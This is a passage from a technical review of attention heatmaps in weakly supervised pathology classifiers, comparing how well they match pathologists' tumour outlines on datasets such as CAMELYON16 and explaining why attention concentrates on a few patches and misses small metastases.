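The oldest way to measure the match is for a pathologist to judge it by eye, and the evidence for CLAM is of this kind. A pathologist roughly outlined the tumour on one representative slide for each of three kidney and two lung cancer subtypes, and on a lymph node with metastases. Lu and colleagues then placed the heatmaps beside the outlines, and did the same for one biopsy of each kidney and lung subtype. High attention generally fell on tumour, and the maps often followed its border with normal tissue. The kidney and lung models had trained only on slides containing tumour, so they had no slides labelled "normal" from which to learn the difference. For a positive lymph node, Lu and colleagues also checked the heatmap against a cytokeratin stain.

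Eleven chosen slides can show that a close match is possible, but not how often it occurs. The same paper warns readers not to expect "pixel-perfect segmentation masks" from attention heatmaps. Unlike a segmentation mask, a heatmap has no boundary until someone picks a threshold, and the apparent edge of a red area depends on the colour scale.

Some studies still judge heatmaps by eye. In *Efficient deep neural networks for cancer detection on histopathology*, Socolovsky, López and colleagues (2025) trained an attention model on slides from more than 1,300 people with suspected or confirmed colorectal tumours and showed some of its heatmaps to pathologists. The researchers concluded that the maps' accuracy was "very high" and called it unfeasible to compute metrics. Their evidence was three slides with hand-drawn outlines and a grid of 48 tumour patches with attention scores above 0.6. The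 grid leaves out tumour patches that scored below 0.6, so it is an example of what the first row of the table describes.

Unlike a formula, a pathologist looking at a heatmap can recognise tumour the annotator missed or see that a red patch is full of lymphocytes. But the judgement that "the map fits" doesn't measure how well it fits. One pathologist may mean that the red area touches every tumour deposit, and another that nothing outside the tumour is red.

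### Overlap with outlines

Bertolini, Le and colleagues (2023), in *From slides (through tiles) to pixels*, measured how much of the highlighted area lay within pathologists' outlines. Their model was built to detect necrosis, or dead tissue, in rat livers from drug-safety studies. It scored each patch and used the highest patch score as the slide's score. The maps came from gradients within each patch, not from attention. At every threshold they tried, 40 to 50% of the highlighted area was inside the outlines on average. They had noticed that the maps tended to follow the border between dead and healthy tissue. A map that straddles a border should be about half inside the outline, so they took the figure as support for the idea that the model had learned to detect the change in tissue rather than the dead tissue itself.

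That reading is plausible, but the number only weakly supports it, because a random map would also have the same precision at every threshold, equal to the outlined share of the tissue. Bertolini and colleagues left out patches without any outlined necrosis, which raises that share. Their observation about borders is still a useful warning for attention maps. A classifier can find a lesion using regions that don't match an annotator's filled-in outline, and its map will then score lower even though it accurately reflects the model.

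In *CAMIL*, Fourkioti, Jin and colleagues (2023) measured overlap for seven slide classifiers on CAMELYON16. Their own model, CAMIL, adjusts the attention on each patch according to neighbouring patches that look similar, so an isolated high-attention patch counts for less. They used Dice to measure overlap on slides with cancer. On normal slides, which have no tumour to outline, they computed specificity, the share of patches that the map correctly leaves unhighlighted.

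| Model | What the map shows | AUC for slides | Dice | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTFD-MIL | Patch scores for tumour | 0.941 | 0.525 | 0.999 |
| CAMIL | Attention | 0.959 | 0.515 | 0.980 |
| CLAM, one branch | Attention | 0.933 | 0.459 | 0.987 |
| GTP | Importance traced through a graph | 0.921 | 0.418 | 0.851 |
| CLAM, one branch per class | Attention | 0.938 | 0.406 | 0.573 |
| DSMIL | Attention | 0.949 | 0.259 | 0.863 |
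| TransMIL | Attention | 0.950 | 0.103 | 0.999 |

At a Dice score of 0.5, the highlighted region and the pathologist's outline overlap in a third of their combined area. The best attention map scores about this much, which is far better than no overlap but well short of a segmentation mask. A model's accuracy on whole slides does not reliably indicate how well its map matches the annotations. TransMIL had the second-highest slide AUC but the lowest Dice score, one fifth of CAMIL's.

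It is unclear how bad TransMIL's map is, though. On the slide they display, Fourkioti and colleagues judge by eye that TransMIL can "precisely pinpoint the cancer-associated regions", although its attention also spreads into the surrounding normal tissue. All seven models were given the same threshold of 0.5, even though their scores are spread very differently. In the four-patch example from the first section, min-max scaling left only one patch above 0.5, so a model with such skewed weights could rank every patch correctly and still get a low Dice score. TransMIL's near-perfect specificity on normal slides would fit a threshold that is too strict for it, but the spread of its attention into normal tissue on the displayed slide suggests one that is too lenient. The area under the precision-recall curve would have helped to distinguish a bad ranking from a bad threshold.

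Mondol, Millar and colleagues (2025) reported both kinds of measure in *GRAPHITE*, using tissue microarrays, in which one slide holds small cylinders of tissue from many patients. The test set was 53 tumour cores, each 1 mm wide and cut into about 500 patches. One breast pathologist, who did not know the patients' clinical or molecular data, outlined the tumour. The attention map had an AUROC of 0.92 and an AUPRC of 0.77, but a mean IoU of only 0.38. Their own method, also called GRAPHITE, merges attention with gradients and with information from three magnifications. It did only slightly better, scoring 0.94, 0.78 and 0.41 respectively.

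The 0.92 and the 0.38 describe the same maps, though the first alone would suggest that they are nearly perfect and the second alone that they are poor. Mondol and colleagues also tested how sensitive the maps are to the threshold, and found that the F1 score (the same as Dice) for attention stayed within 5% of its best value over 60% of the threshold scale. If the threshold used for the IoU was in that range, a different choice would not have helped much. The results also provide little evidence about small metastases, because these cores came from tumours and were a tiny fraction of the size of a lymph-node slide.

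### A comparison across three datasets

*Beyond accuracy* (Keshvarikhojasteh, Aubreville and colleagues, 2025) reports the most systematic of these tests. The test was meant to measure "reliability", which the paper defines as a model's consistent focus on diagnostically relevant regions. This report calls that agreement, as distinct from faithfulness.

The researchers used CAMELYON16, CATCH (350 slides of seven kinds of skin tumour in dogs), and 1,038 breast cancer slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection. The models had to name the tumour type on the dog slides and distinguish ductal from lobular cancer on the TCGA slides. CAMELYON16 and CATCH came with tumour outlines, and the researchers drew outlines for the TCGA test slides with a pathologist's help. They trained each model five times from different random starting points, using ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet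 as the encoder. They left slides without tumour out of the agreement scores.

Besides AUPRC and rank correlation, they computed mutual information, which measures how much knowing a patch's score reduces uncertainty about whether the patch lies inside the outline, and is zero if the two are unrelated. It doesn't show the direction of the relationship, so a map with reliably low scores over tumour could in principle have the same mutual information as one with reliably high scores there.

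The next table shows averages over the three datasets, followed by two results for CAMELYON16 alone. ABMIL is Ilse and colleagues' attention pooling method. ACMIL and MADMIL compute several sets of attention weights, which the researchers averaged to make one map. Max pooling keeps the largest value of each feature across the slide's patches, and its map is based on the patches these values come from. The model in the last row scores every patch separately and averages the scores.

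| Model | Mutual information | Rank correlation | AUPRC | AUPRC, CAMELYON16 | AUC for slides, CAMELYON16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABMIL | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| CLAM | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| DTFD | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| ACMIL | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| MADMIL | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Max pooling | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
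| Mean of patch scores | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

Keshvarikhojasteh and colleagues ranked the models by the sum of the three agreement measures. The mean of patch scores came first, followed by ACMIL, MADMIL and CLAM, and they recommend the top-ranked model as a strong, trustworthy baseline. That recommendation is hard to accept for lymph nodes. Although the model agrees best with the pathologists about where the tumour is, its AUC for classifying CAMELYON16 slides is 0.58, close to guessing. This may be because of the arithmetic described in the first section. Its patch scores can identify a small deposit correctly, but the deposit barely changes an average over thousands of patches. The model also has no attention weights, so its first place is not evidence for attention heatmaps.

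The ranking also depends on which metrics and datasets are included. If mutual information is left out, the top-ranked method ties with ACMIL and MADMIL. Its lead comes mainly from CAMELYON16. On the dog and breast slides, ordinary attention pooling had better rank correlation and AUPRC than the top-ranked method.

Max pooling performs worst, and the paper calls it unsuitable for real-world use because its maps miss the tumour despite good slide accuracy. Another result in the paper suggests that the fault may lie in the map. A related model scores every patch and takes the highest score for the slide. When the researchers drew its map from the selected patch alone, its AUPRC on CAMELYON16 was 0.20. When they used the patch scores instead, with the same model and predictions, it was 0.55, though this varied widely between training runs. "Reliability" in this sense therefore depends on both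 the model and how its map is drawn.

Attention maps match pathologists' outlines moderately well. Max pooling's maps have almost no relation to the outlines, so its AUPRC values are probably close to chance: 0.23 for lymph nodes, 0.65 for dog tumours and 0.61 for breast cancer. Attention pooling reached 0.59, 0.91 and 0.82, clearly better than chance on all three datasets. For dog tumours, however, the chance level was already high because tumour fills much of those slides. The differences between the attention models are small.

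The dispute about language models left open whether a classifier needs attention at all. On the breast cancer slides it did not, since a plain average of the patch vectors had an AUC of 0.98, against 0.95 for attention pooling. The attention map still matches the tumour outlines fairly well.

The researchers also trained additive versions of the models, which build a slide's prediction from patch scores, and compared each model's attention map with a map of its patch scores. On CAMELYON16, the patch-score maps matched the pathologists' annotations less well, even though they are more faithful to how the models compute their predictions. For additive ABMIL, the attention map had an AUPRC of 0.62 and the patch-score map had 0.48. CLAM and ACMIL showed the same pattern.

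All these figures might be higher with a current pathology encoder in place of ResNet-50.

### Highlights on normal tissue

A low score can mean that the heatmap gave tumour little attention or that it highlighted other tissue. Highlights on normal tissue are easier to notice, and they occur even when the prediction is right. Socolovsky and colleagues found slides that their model correctly called normal but on which it gave healthy bowel lining attention scores well above 0.5. They suspect that this came from their training data, in which tumour slides contained so little healthy lining that its presence was good evidence for "normal". Other highlighted patches contained dense clusters of lymphocytes, which are an immune response to colorectal cancer in some patients but also occur in other conditions. Socolovsky and colleagues regard these clusters as a possible source of false alarms.

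CLAM's specificity of 0.573 in the CAMIL comparison may have a related cause. On normal slides, the version with one branch per class highlighted over 40% of the patches, while the single-branch version highlighted about 1%. If the first version's maps came from the "normal" branch, as they would under CLAM's own procedure, the highlighted patches were evidence that the slide was normal, not tissue mistaken for tumour.

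Hashimoto and colleagues propose a statistical test for whether a highlighted patch is unusual when no pathologist has outlined the tumour. It compares the patch with similar normal tissue, but an ordinary comparison would be misleading because the model has already selected the patch for looking unusual. If a thousand people each toss a fair coin ten times, one of them will probably get ten heads. An ordinary test of that person's coin would ignore how the person was chosen, calculate a probability of 1 in 1,024, and suggest that the coin is unfair. Similarly, some normal patches among the thousands on a slide will stand out by chance, and testing only those in the ordinary way will make too many of them look significant.

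The comparison tissue is also selected, and this has the opposite effect. Normal lymph node contains many kinds of tissue, so comparing every patch with the same example would make little sense. Hashimoto and colleagues instead find the three normal patches most similar to the highlighted one and use the most central of them as the reference. Choosing a similar reference makes the difference look smaller, so an ordinary test was usually too cautious in their simulations. When they made the selection by attention very strict and stopped choosing references by similarity, the ordinary test gave far too many false positives.

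Their solution is called selective inference. It treats each patch's vector as a true signal plus random noise, and measures the distance $T$ between the highlighted patch and its reference. It then asks how often a distance as large as the observed one, $t$, would arise if the two had the same signal, counting only those outcomes of the noise that would have led to the same choices:

$$p = P\left(T \ge t \;\middle|\; \text{same patch highlighted, same reference chosen}\right)$$

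In the coin example, this amounts to comparing the winner with other winners and not with people in general.

For CAMELYON16, Hashimoto and colleagues used slides from only one of the two hospitals and included only macrometastases. They used UNI2 to encode patches about half a millimetre wide. They selected patches by the raw attention score, before the softmax, using a threshold that only 5% of patches from a separate set of normal slides exceeded. Raw scores, unlike softmax weights, don't have to sum to 1 on every slide, so a slide without tumour can have hardly any highlighted patches. The 30 normal test slides had 297 highlighted patches in total, about 10 each, compared with 1,962 on the 9 tumour slides, or 218 each.

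On the tumour slides, 57.0% of the highlighted patches differed significantly from similar normal tissue. On the normal slides, 3.7% did, close to the 5% false-alarm rate that the test allows by design. With the Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for multiple testing, only 11.7% of the highlighted patches on the tumour slides would have counted as significantly different. Because the test is strict, the 57.0% result is good evidence that, on slides with large tumours, attention isn't just highlighting chance oddities.

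The remaining 43% are not all false highlights. A test can miss a real difference, and the published rates don't separate patches inside the tumour outlines from those outside. In one pictured case, a whole region received high attention but did not differ significantly from its normal references, which does look like a false highlight. Not every significant patch is tumour, either. The references came from only 11 normal slides, and healthy tissue of a kind missing from them would also look different. The test provides evidence for or against a red patch being abnormal, but a pathologist still has to examine the patch.

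### Limits of the outlines

Every figure in this section is based on the assumption that an expert's outline is correct. This matters more for small tumours. A round deposit 0.2 mm across has the area of about eight patches at 40×, but it touches about 15 and completely encloses at most four. Researchers have to decide which of these count as tumour. Fourkioti and colleagues counted a patch if at least 20% of it lay inside the outline. If patches had to be completely enclosed to count, a map highlighting all 15 would have a Dice score of only about 0.4, even though it covered the whole deposit and every highlighted patch contained some tumour. This choice hardly matters for a macrometastasis, because most of its patches are well inside the outline.

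Which tissue to include in an outline is also a matter of convention. Mondol and colleagues' pathologist included the connective tissue and immune cells within the tumour but excluded dead tissue. Against this outline, a map that highlighted only the cancer cells would have lower recall, and one that highlighted dead tissue would have lower precision. Bertolini and colleagues describe drawing outlines as error-prone and note that pathologists don't mark every lesion.

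Mondol and colleagues point out that pathologists also disagree with one another, but the reference annotations for their 53 cores come from one person, which makes a middling Dice score hard to interpret. A map that scored 0.5 would be far worse than a second pathologist whose outlines scored 0.9 against the first's, but almost as good as one whose outlines scored 0.6. Measuring agreement between pathologists requires at least two people to outline the same slides independently.

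For some tasks, nobody can outline exactly the tissue a heatmap should highlight. In the breast cancer task, tumour outlines show where the evidence for "ductal" or "lobular" must lie, but not which part of the tumour distinguishes the two. In prostate cancer, the grade depends on how the glands are arranged, so the evidence is in the relation between patches rather than in any one patch. Outlining the evidence for a mutation is harder still, because a pathologist can outline the tumour but usually can't see which cells carry the mutation or how it affects their appearance. Comparing the heatmap with the tumour outline is then only a very basic check that the map leaves out fat, glass and normal tissue. Even if they match, the classifier could be responding to something in the tumour that has nothing to do with the mutation.

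Lu and colleagues hope that researchers will use attention heatmaps to discover unknown signs of disease by looking for features that highly attended regions share. No expert would have outlined an unknown sign, so a heatmap that highlighted one might well differ from the annotations. Researchers could not tell from agreement scores whether the difference was a discovery or a mistake.

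## Where and why attention leaves out tumour tissue

A low agreement score can come from two kinds of failure. In the first, the classifier correctly labels the slide positive, but its heatmap shows low attention over most of the tumour. A pathologist who relied on the map would only underestimate the tumour's extent. In the second, the tumour gets so little attention that the classifier labels the slide normal, so the diagnosis is wrong too. The first failure mostly affects large tumours and results from how training adjusts the attention weights. Classifiers tend to miss small tumours altogether.

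### How training concentrates attention

Consider again a linear classifier, in which patch $k$ has attention weight $a_k$ and evidence $s_k$, and the slide's score is $S = \sum_k a_k s_k$. Suppose a training step slightly raises the raw attention score $e_k$ of one patch. The softmax gives that patch more weight, at a rate of $a_k(1-a_k)$, and takes the same total from the others, each of which loses weight at a rate of $a_k a_j$. Adding up the effects on the slide's score gives

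$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial e_k} = a_k(1-a_k)\,s_k - \sum_{j \neq k} a_k a_j s_j = a_k\,(s_k - S),$$

a result that *CAR-MIL* derives in its supplement. The slide's own score appears on the right because it is the attention-weighted mean of the evidence.

On a positive slide, training tries to raise $S$. With the usual loss $-\log p$, where $p = 1/(1+e^{-S})$ is the predicted probability of tumour, and a learning rate $\eta$, one step would change the raw score of patch $k$ by

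$$\Delta e_k = \eta\,(1-p)\,a_k\,(s_k - S).$$

A real training step can't change each patch's raw score separately, because the network computes all the scores from the same learned parameters, so the scores of patches that look alike change together. But the formula shows the direction and size of each patch's contribution to that step.

The last factor compares a patch's evidence with the slide's current score, not with zero, so only patches with evidence above that score gain attention. If the slide's score is 5, a tumour patch with evidence of +4 loses attention, even though +4 is strong evidence for tumour. The factor $a_k$ means that patches that already have a lot of attention gain it fastest. The formula has no term that rewards covering the whole tumour, and once the classifier is confident, $1-p$ is close to zero, so attention hardly changes from then on.

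### A tumour of 1,000 patches

In an invented example, a slide has 10,000 patches, of which a pathologist would outline 1,000 as tumour. At 40×, those 1,000 patches would make a round deposit about 2.3 mm across, just large enough to be a macrometastasis. Ten of the tumour patches look especially typical and have evidence of +6. The other 990 have +4, and normal patches have −1.

Before training, every patch has the same weight of 0.0001. The slide's score is about −0.5, so all the tumour patches are above it and all of them gain attention. The ten typical patches gain fastest, and every gain increases the factor $a_k$, so their lead grows. The other tumour patches start to lose attention only when the slide's score passes 4. By then the predicted probability is already 0.98, and the pull in either direction is weak. Most of the tumour therefore falls behind without training ever pushing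 it down much. Suppose training ends with these weights:

| Patches | Number | Weight of each | Combined weight | Evidence | Evidence minus slide score | Min-max value | Percentile value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical tumour | 10 | 0.09 | 0.90 | +6 | +0.25 | 1.00 | above 0.999 |
| Other tumour | 990 | 0.00009 | 0.09 | +4 | −1.75 | 0.001 | 0.90 to 0.999 |
| Normal tissue | 9,000 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | −1 | −6.75 | 0.000 | below 0.90 |

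The slide's score is 5.75, which gives a predicted probability of 0.997. If the same 0.99 of attention were spread evenly over the whole tumour, the score would be 3.97 and the probability 0.98. The slide is classified correctly either way, but the loss is slightly lower when attention is concentrated.

With min-max colours, the heatmap shows a hot spot covering 1% of the tumour, and the rest of the tumour looks like normal tissue, whereas percentile colours make the whole tumour red. At a threshold of 0.5, the min-max map has a Dice score of 0.02, while a map that highlights the top tenth of patches has a Dice score of 1. The patch-level AUC is 1 because every tumour patch ranks above every normal one.

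Tumour shown in a cold colour may still rank above everything else on the slide, and a different colour scale is then enough to reveal it. If tumour patches rank below normal tissue, no colour scale will make them stand out.

### Concentration in trained classifiers

The invented weights are fairly close to measured ones. In *Attention-Challenging Multiple Instance Learning for Whole Slide Image Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) added up the ten largest attention weights per slide in standard attention pooling. Those ten patches held more than 85% of all attention on lymph nodes, breast tissue and liquid-based cytology (loose cells instead of tissue). Yet 129 of the 155 tumour slides they counted in CAMELYON16 contain between 10 and 20,000 tumour patches.

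A few patches can be enough to classify a slide with a large tumour. The classifier in *Diagnose Like a Pathologist* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) processes a slide at low magnification and passes only the patches with the highest attention to the next magnification. The number of patches passed on mattered a great deal on CAMELYON16, but hardly at all on kidney cancer slides, where tumour can fill around 80% of the tissue and as few as seven patches were enough. Training on slides like the kidney ones therefore does little to make a network attend to more tumour patches than it needs for classification.

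The tumour patches that attention misses are sometimes similar to one another. On one CAMELYON16 slide, test_090, Zhang and colleagues plotted the vectors of all tumour patches so that similar patches lay close together, and the patches formed two main groups. Standard attention pooling gave high attention mostly to patches in one group and neglected the other. They attribute this to neural networks' tendency to learn the simplest pattern that lowers the loss and ignore harder ones. The formula above gives a more specific explanation, in which a group with somewhat lower evidence gains attention more slowly and then stops gaining.

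However, their definition of "active" may exaggerate how much tumour tissue attention left out. A patch counted as active if its weight exceeded $1/N$, its equal share on a slide with $N$ patches. On the invented slide this limit is 0.0001, so the 990 ordinary tumour patches, with 0.00009 each, would all count as inactive even though they outrank all the normal tissue. The plot shows that one kind of tumour on the plotted slide received much more attention than the other, but not that the other kind ranked below normal tissue.

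### When normal tissue outranks tumour

In an early test, tumour tended to receive less attention than normal tissue. Pirovano, Heuberger and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability for Computer-aided Diagnosis tools on Whole Slide Imaging*, trained an attention classifier with a ResNet-50 encoder on 216 slides from CAMELYON16. It classified the 129 test slides with an AUC of 0.83, but its attention weights separated tumour patches from normal ones with an AUC of only 0.421. This is worse than chance, so reversing the heatmap's colours would have matched the annotations better.

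The same classifier contained better information about where the tumour was. Pirovano and colleagues used gradients to find the features (entries of the patch vectors) that mattered most for the "tumour" prediction, and coloured each patch by the average of those features. This map located tumour with an AUC of 0.739. They also trained a second classifier, CHOWDER, which scores every patch and bases its decision on the five highest and five lowest scores. CHOWDER was about as accurate on whole slides, at 0.82, but its patch scores located tumour with an AUC of only 0.684. A map made from its important features reached 0.884.

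Pirovano and colleagues explain the poor attention map by noting that one tumour patch is enough to label a slide, so the network doesn't need to find the rest. This explains why the network ignores tumour, but if it found a few tumour patches and treated the rest like normal tissue, its attention would still have an AUC of about 0.5 or slightly more. For tumour to get less attention than normal tissue, something has to raise the attention on normal tissue.

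Negative slides can do this. On a slide labelled normal, training tries to lower $S$, and the formula changes sign:

$$\Delta e_k = -\eta\,p\,a_k\,(s_k - S).$$

During training on negative slides, attention rises on the patches with the lowest evidence, which are those that most clearly indicate "normal". In basic attention pooling, a patch's raw score depends only on its own appearance, so the same kind of tissue also gets a high raw score on positive slides, where it draws attention away from the tumour. Training on positive slides lowers that score again, so it ends up somewhere in between. This may have happened in the 2020 classifier, although the published results can't confirm it. CLAM's version with a separate attention branch for each class reduces the conflict, because evidence for "normal" can collect in its own branch.

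Zhang and colleagues display three normal slides that show the expected pattern. Standard attention pooling focused mainly on particular kinds of tissue, such as fat, and gave little attention to the rest. They point out that a reader could wrongly conclude that only the fat was normal.

The same preference can lead a classifier to call a positive slide negative. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues examined one such case, test_066, a CAMELYON16 slide with a metastasis that their classifier missed. The classifier used CTransPath, one of the earlier pathology encoders. Its attention was strongest over fat and fairly weak over the tumour. When the researchers removed the fat patches and ran the classifier again, it correctly called the slide positive, and its attention was strongest over the tumour.

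In the second section's example, the slide with fat, tumour and stroma was still classified as tumour when the fat had a weight of 0.6. With weights of 0.85 for fat, 0.10 for tumour and 0.05 for stroma, and the same evidence of −1, +4 and 0, the slide's score would be −0.45 and the answer would be "no tumour". Without the fat, the tumour's weight would rise to 0.67 and the score to about 2.7.

In basic attention pooling, removing patches multiplies all the remaining weights by the same factor, so it can't change their order. The tumour is the hottest tissue in the new heatmap, so it must already have ranked second to the fat in the original. The attention network had therefore given the tumour a high score before the fat was removed, although the new heatmap makes it look as though the tumour became important only afterwards.

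Kaczmarzyk and colleagues added the fat from test_066 to the other 48 positive test slides to see how general the problem was. The classifier based on CTransPath then missed one slide it had previously classified correctly, and classifiers based on four other pathology encoders missed between one and five more. Fat from this slide can therefore make a classifier miss a metastasis on another slide, but it rarely does. The attention heatmap led the researchers to suspect the fat, but only removing the fat showed that it had caused the error on test_066.

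### Small tumours

Normal tissue can outweigh a small tumour deposit even without high attention weights, because there are so many normal patches. Unless the weights on these patches are extremely small, their sum pulls the slide vector towards those of normal slides. Su, Rezapour and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Attention2Minority* for tumours that fill less than 1% of a slide.

If $m$ of a slide's $K$ patches contain tumour, those patches receive half of the attention only when each has $(K-m)/m$ times the weight of a normal patch. With 1,000 tumour patches among 10,000, that is a factor of 9, which requires a gap of 2.2 between the raw scores of tumour and normal patches. With ten tumour patches, it is a factor of 999 and a gap of 6.9. In the model used by Hashimoto and colleagues, no patch can have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another, so those ten patches could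 receive at most 0.3% of the attention. Their tests included only macrometastases, where this limit matters less.

Small tumours also contribute less to the network's training. At the start, every patch has roughly the same weight, so ten tumour patches together have about a hundredth of the influence on the attention network that 1,000 would have. Yet small tumours are the cases where the network must separate tumour from normal tissue most sharply. It can still learn to recognise small deposits from the macrometastases on other slides, provided they look alike.

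To measure the effect on diagnosis, Su and colleagues divided the CAMELYON16 slides with metastases into four groups by the share of patches containing tumour, from under 0.5% to over 10%. The existing classifiers they tested detected fewer of the positive slides as this share fell. Overall, standard attention pooling with an encoder trained on everyday photographs missed 16 of the 49 positive test slides.

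Some classifiers exclude low-attention areas from further analysis. ZoomMIL, introduced in *Differentiable Zooming for Multiple Instance Learning on Whole-Slide Images* (Thandiackal, Chen and colleagues, 2022), first processes a lymph-node slide at 10×. It then selects the 300 patches with the highest attention and processes only those areas at 20×, which cuts computation by more than half. But a patch at 10× is about a quarter of a millimetre wide, so the smallest micrometastasis fills at most half of one.

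Thandiackal and colleagues show two slides with extremely small metastases that got low attention, so ZoomMIL never examined them at 20× and misclassified both slides. ZoomMIL removes the small contribution that a low-attention patch would still make at full magnification in ordinary attention pooling. On slides with such tiny metastases, attention was somewhat higher around the edge of the tissue. Metastases usually appear just under the capsule of a lymph node, so the network may have learned where they tend to occur without being able to detect them at the lower magnification. On average, ZoomMIL's accuracy was only 1.1 percentage points below that of the best classifier in the comparison, a difference of one or two test slides.

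A small deposit can also get little attention when the same slide contains a large one. Xiong and colleagues compared heatmaps on a CAMELYON16 slide with tumour deposits of different sizes. CLAM's map covered most of the macrometastasis but did poorly on the micrometastasis and the isolated tumour cells, and it also highlighted more normal tissue. The map from their own classifier showed the small deposits too, though with lower scores than the large one. This is one chosen slide, but the training formula would predict the same result. The macrometastasis alone makes the classifier confident, so $1-p$ is close to zero and training does almost nothing to raise attention on the small deposits. The slide's label is correct either way, but the map would be incomplete where a pathologist looking for further deposits most needs help.

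### Results with current encoders

Much of this evidence comes from encoders that developers have since replaced. *CAR-MIL* repeated the comparison on CAMELYON16 with UNI, a pathology foundation model, and measured how well attention ranks tumour patches. Averaged over three training runs, standard attention pooling had an AUPRC of 0.93 and CLAM had 0.94. Both had 0.59 with ResNet-50 in the three-dataset comparison described earlier. The studies differ in more than the encoder, but a gap this large suggests that a good encoder solves much of the ranking problem. It probably does this by giving different-looking tumour patches more similar vectors, so less of the tumour has below-average evidence.

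Attention can miss small deposits and still reach an AUPRC of 0.93. Macrometastases supply most of the tumour patches in CAMELYON16, so if the AUPRC is calculated over all patches together, a few dozen missed patches in a micrometastasis hardly affect it. The figure is also consistent with the finding that ten patches hold most of the attention, because AUPRC depends only on how patches rank by attention.

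*Aligning Cellular Sheaves with Classifier Attention for Interpretable Weakly-Supervised Pathology Localization* (2026) reports a much less favourable result. It calculates the patch-level AUC separately for each of the 49 positive test slides and then averages the results, so a slide with a tiny deposit counts as much as one full of tumour. Standard attention pooling scored 0.717, which is well above the 0.421 from 2020 but still means that a normal patch outranks a tumour patch in more than a quarter of comparisons. The result comes from a single training run, and averaging by slide is only one possible reason why it is so much lower than the *CAR-MIL* result would suggest. Averaging by slide is the better way to test whether attention finds small tumours, ideally with separate results for each size of metastasis.

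A better encoder did not help every design. With UNI, TransMIL classified slides with an AUC of 0.999, but its attention had an AUPRC of only 0.28. Among the results with current encoders, this is the clearest case of a correct diagnosis with a heatmap that misses the tumour. TransMIL's low Dice score in the earlier comparison could have been due to an unsuitable threshold, but AUPRC does not depend on a single threshold, so here the attention ranks the patches poorly. TransMIL mixes information between patches before pooling, so the evidence for a metastasis may end up in the vectors of patches that contain no tumour.

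Some of the tumour patches that attention appears to miss contain very little tumour. *Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis* (2026) counts a patch as tumour if at least 1% of it lies inside the tumour outline. At 20×, 1% of a patch is about 160 square micrometres, roughly the area of one large cell. An attention network makes only a small mistake if it gives a low weight to a patch that barely meets this threshold. The 20% threshold used by Fourkioti and colleagues leaves fewer patches with so little tumour in the tumour class.

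### Spreading attention over more of the tumour

Developers have tried to make attention cover more tumour, usually hoping to improve diagnoses as well as heatmaps. Zhang and colleagues noticed that validation loss, the error on slides kept out of training, was higher when attention was more concentrated. They concluded that their networks were overfitting by relying on a few patches in the training slides that did not generalise to new slides.

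The ACMIL method uses several attention branches, five in the best version, and penalises them for producing similar heatmaps. During training it also randomly sets some of the ten highest attention weights to zero and shares their weight among the remaining patches, so the classifier has to learn from other patches too. Setting all ten to zero every time made the results worse, presumably because it removes the best evidence. After training, the classifier uses all patches again.

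On test_090, one of the five branches attended to the group of tumour patches that standard attention had missed. Across CAMELYON16, the random masking reduced the top ten patches' share of attention from 0.87 to 0.6. Slide AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.84 with an encoder trained on everyday photographs, and from 0.945 to 0.974 with one trained on pathology slides.

The maps improved less. Zhang and colleagues measured them with FROC (free-response receiver operating characteristic), the score from the original CAMELYON16 competition, and it rose only from 0.399 to 0.423. FROC is the share of tumour deposits that a method finds, averaged over several permitted numbers of false alarms per slide. One reason for the small gain may be that FROC counts a deposit as found after a single hit, so covering more of it does not raise the score. But measures that reward coverage also show little improvement.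 ACMIL had the same AUPRC as standard attention on CAMELYON16 in the comparison that used ResNet-50, and 0.95 against 0.93 in the *CAR-MIL* comparison, which used UNI. Spreading the weights makes more tumour visible on a min-max map, but it has done little to improve how the patches are ranked.

Ye and colleagues blame the softmax, whose exponential turns moderate differences in raw score into huge differences in weight. They propose a normalised sigmoid:

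$$a_k = \frac{\mathrm{sigm}(e_k)}{\sum_{j} \mathrm{sigm}(e_j)}.$$

For two tumour patches with raw scores of 6 and 2, the softmax gives the first about 55 times the weight of the second. The normalised sigmoid gives it only 1.13 times the weight, because both scores are on the flat upper part of the sigmoid curve. Dividing all raw scores by a constant before the softmax would also even out the weights of the tumour patches, but it would raise the weights of normal tissue.

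The exponential helps, however, when the tumour is small. Suppose ten tumour patches have raw scores of 6 and the other 9,990 patches have −6. The tumour gets 99% of the attention with the softmax but 29% with the normalised sigmoid, because the sigmoid's small weights on the many normal patches add up. Flattening the weights helps to show all of a large tumour but can dilute the attention on a small one, unless the network learns to give normal tissue even lower raw scores.

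Ye and colleagues apply the normalised sigmoid in a second copy of the attention network that changes slowly during training, and train the main network, which keeps its softmax, to produce similar weights. They don't use the sigmoid directly in the classifier because it made training worse. Adding this method to standard attention pooling raised the AUC on CAMELYON16 from 0.945 to 0.967, so there is no sign that it harmed detection of small tumours overall. On the slides they show, their heatmaps cover nearly all the tumour, whereas TransMIL's cover only part.

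These methods change the classifier as well as its heatmap. If a trained classifier gives 90% of its attention to ten patches, a map with ten hot spots shows its weights correctly. Evening out the colours afterwards would make the map look better without making the classifier use more of the tumour. ACMIL's masking forces the classifier to learn from other patches too, which is why it can improve the diagnosis.

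### Removing normal tissue before pooling

SiiMIL, a method by Su and colleagues, discards normal tissue before the attention network runs, to raise the share of tumour patches. It first selects up to 100 representative patches from each normal training slide. It then compares every patch of a new slide with this collection and keeps only the 30% that resemble it least for attention pooling. The researchers report a two- to fourfold increase in the share of tumour patches, although keeping 30% of the patches can raise it by a factor of at most 3.3.

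The AUC rose from 0.838 to 0.923, and the classifier detected 37 of the 49 positive test slides (0.76) instead of 33 (0.67). In the examples shown, the new heatmaps highlighted small tumours that standard attention had not. The 12 remaining misses are not surprising, because by the arithmetic above, cutting the normal tissue to a third only reduces the gap in raw scores that ten tumour patches need from 6.9 to about 5.7.

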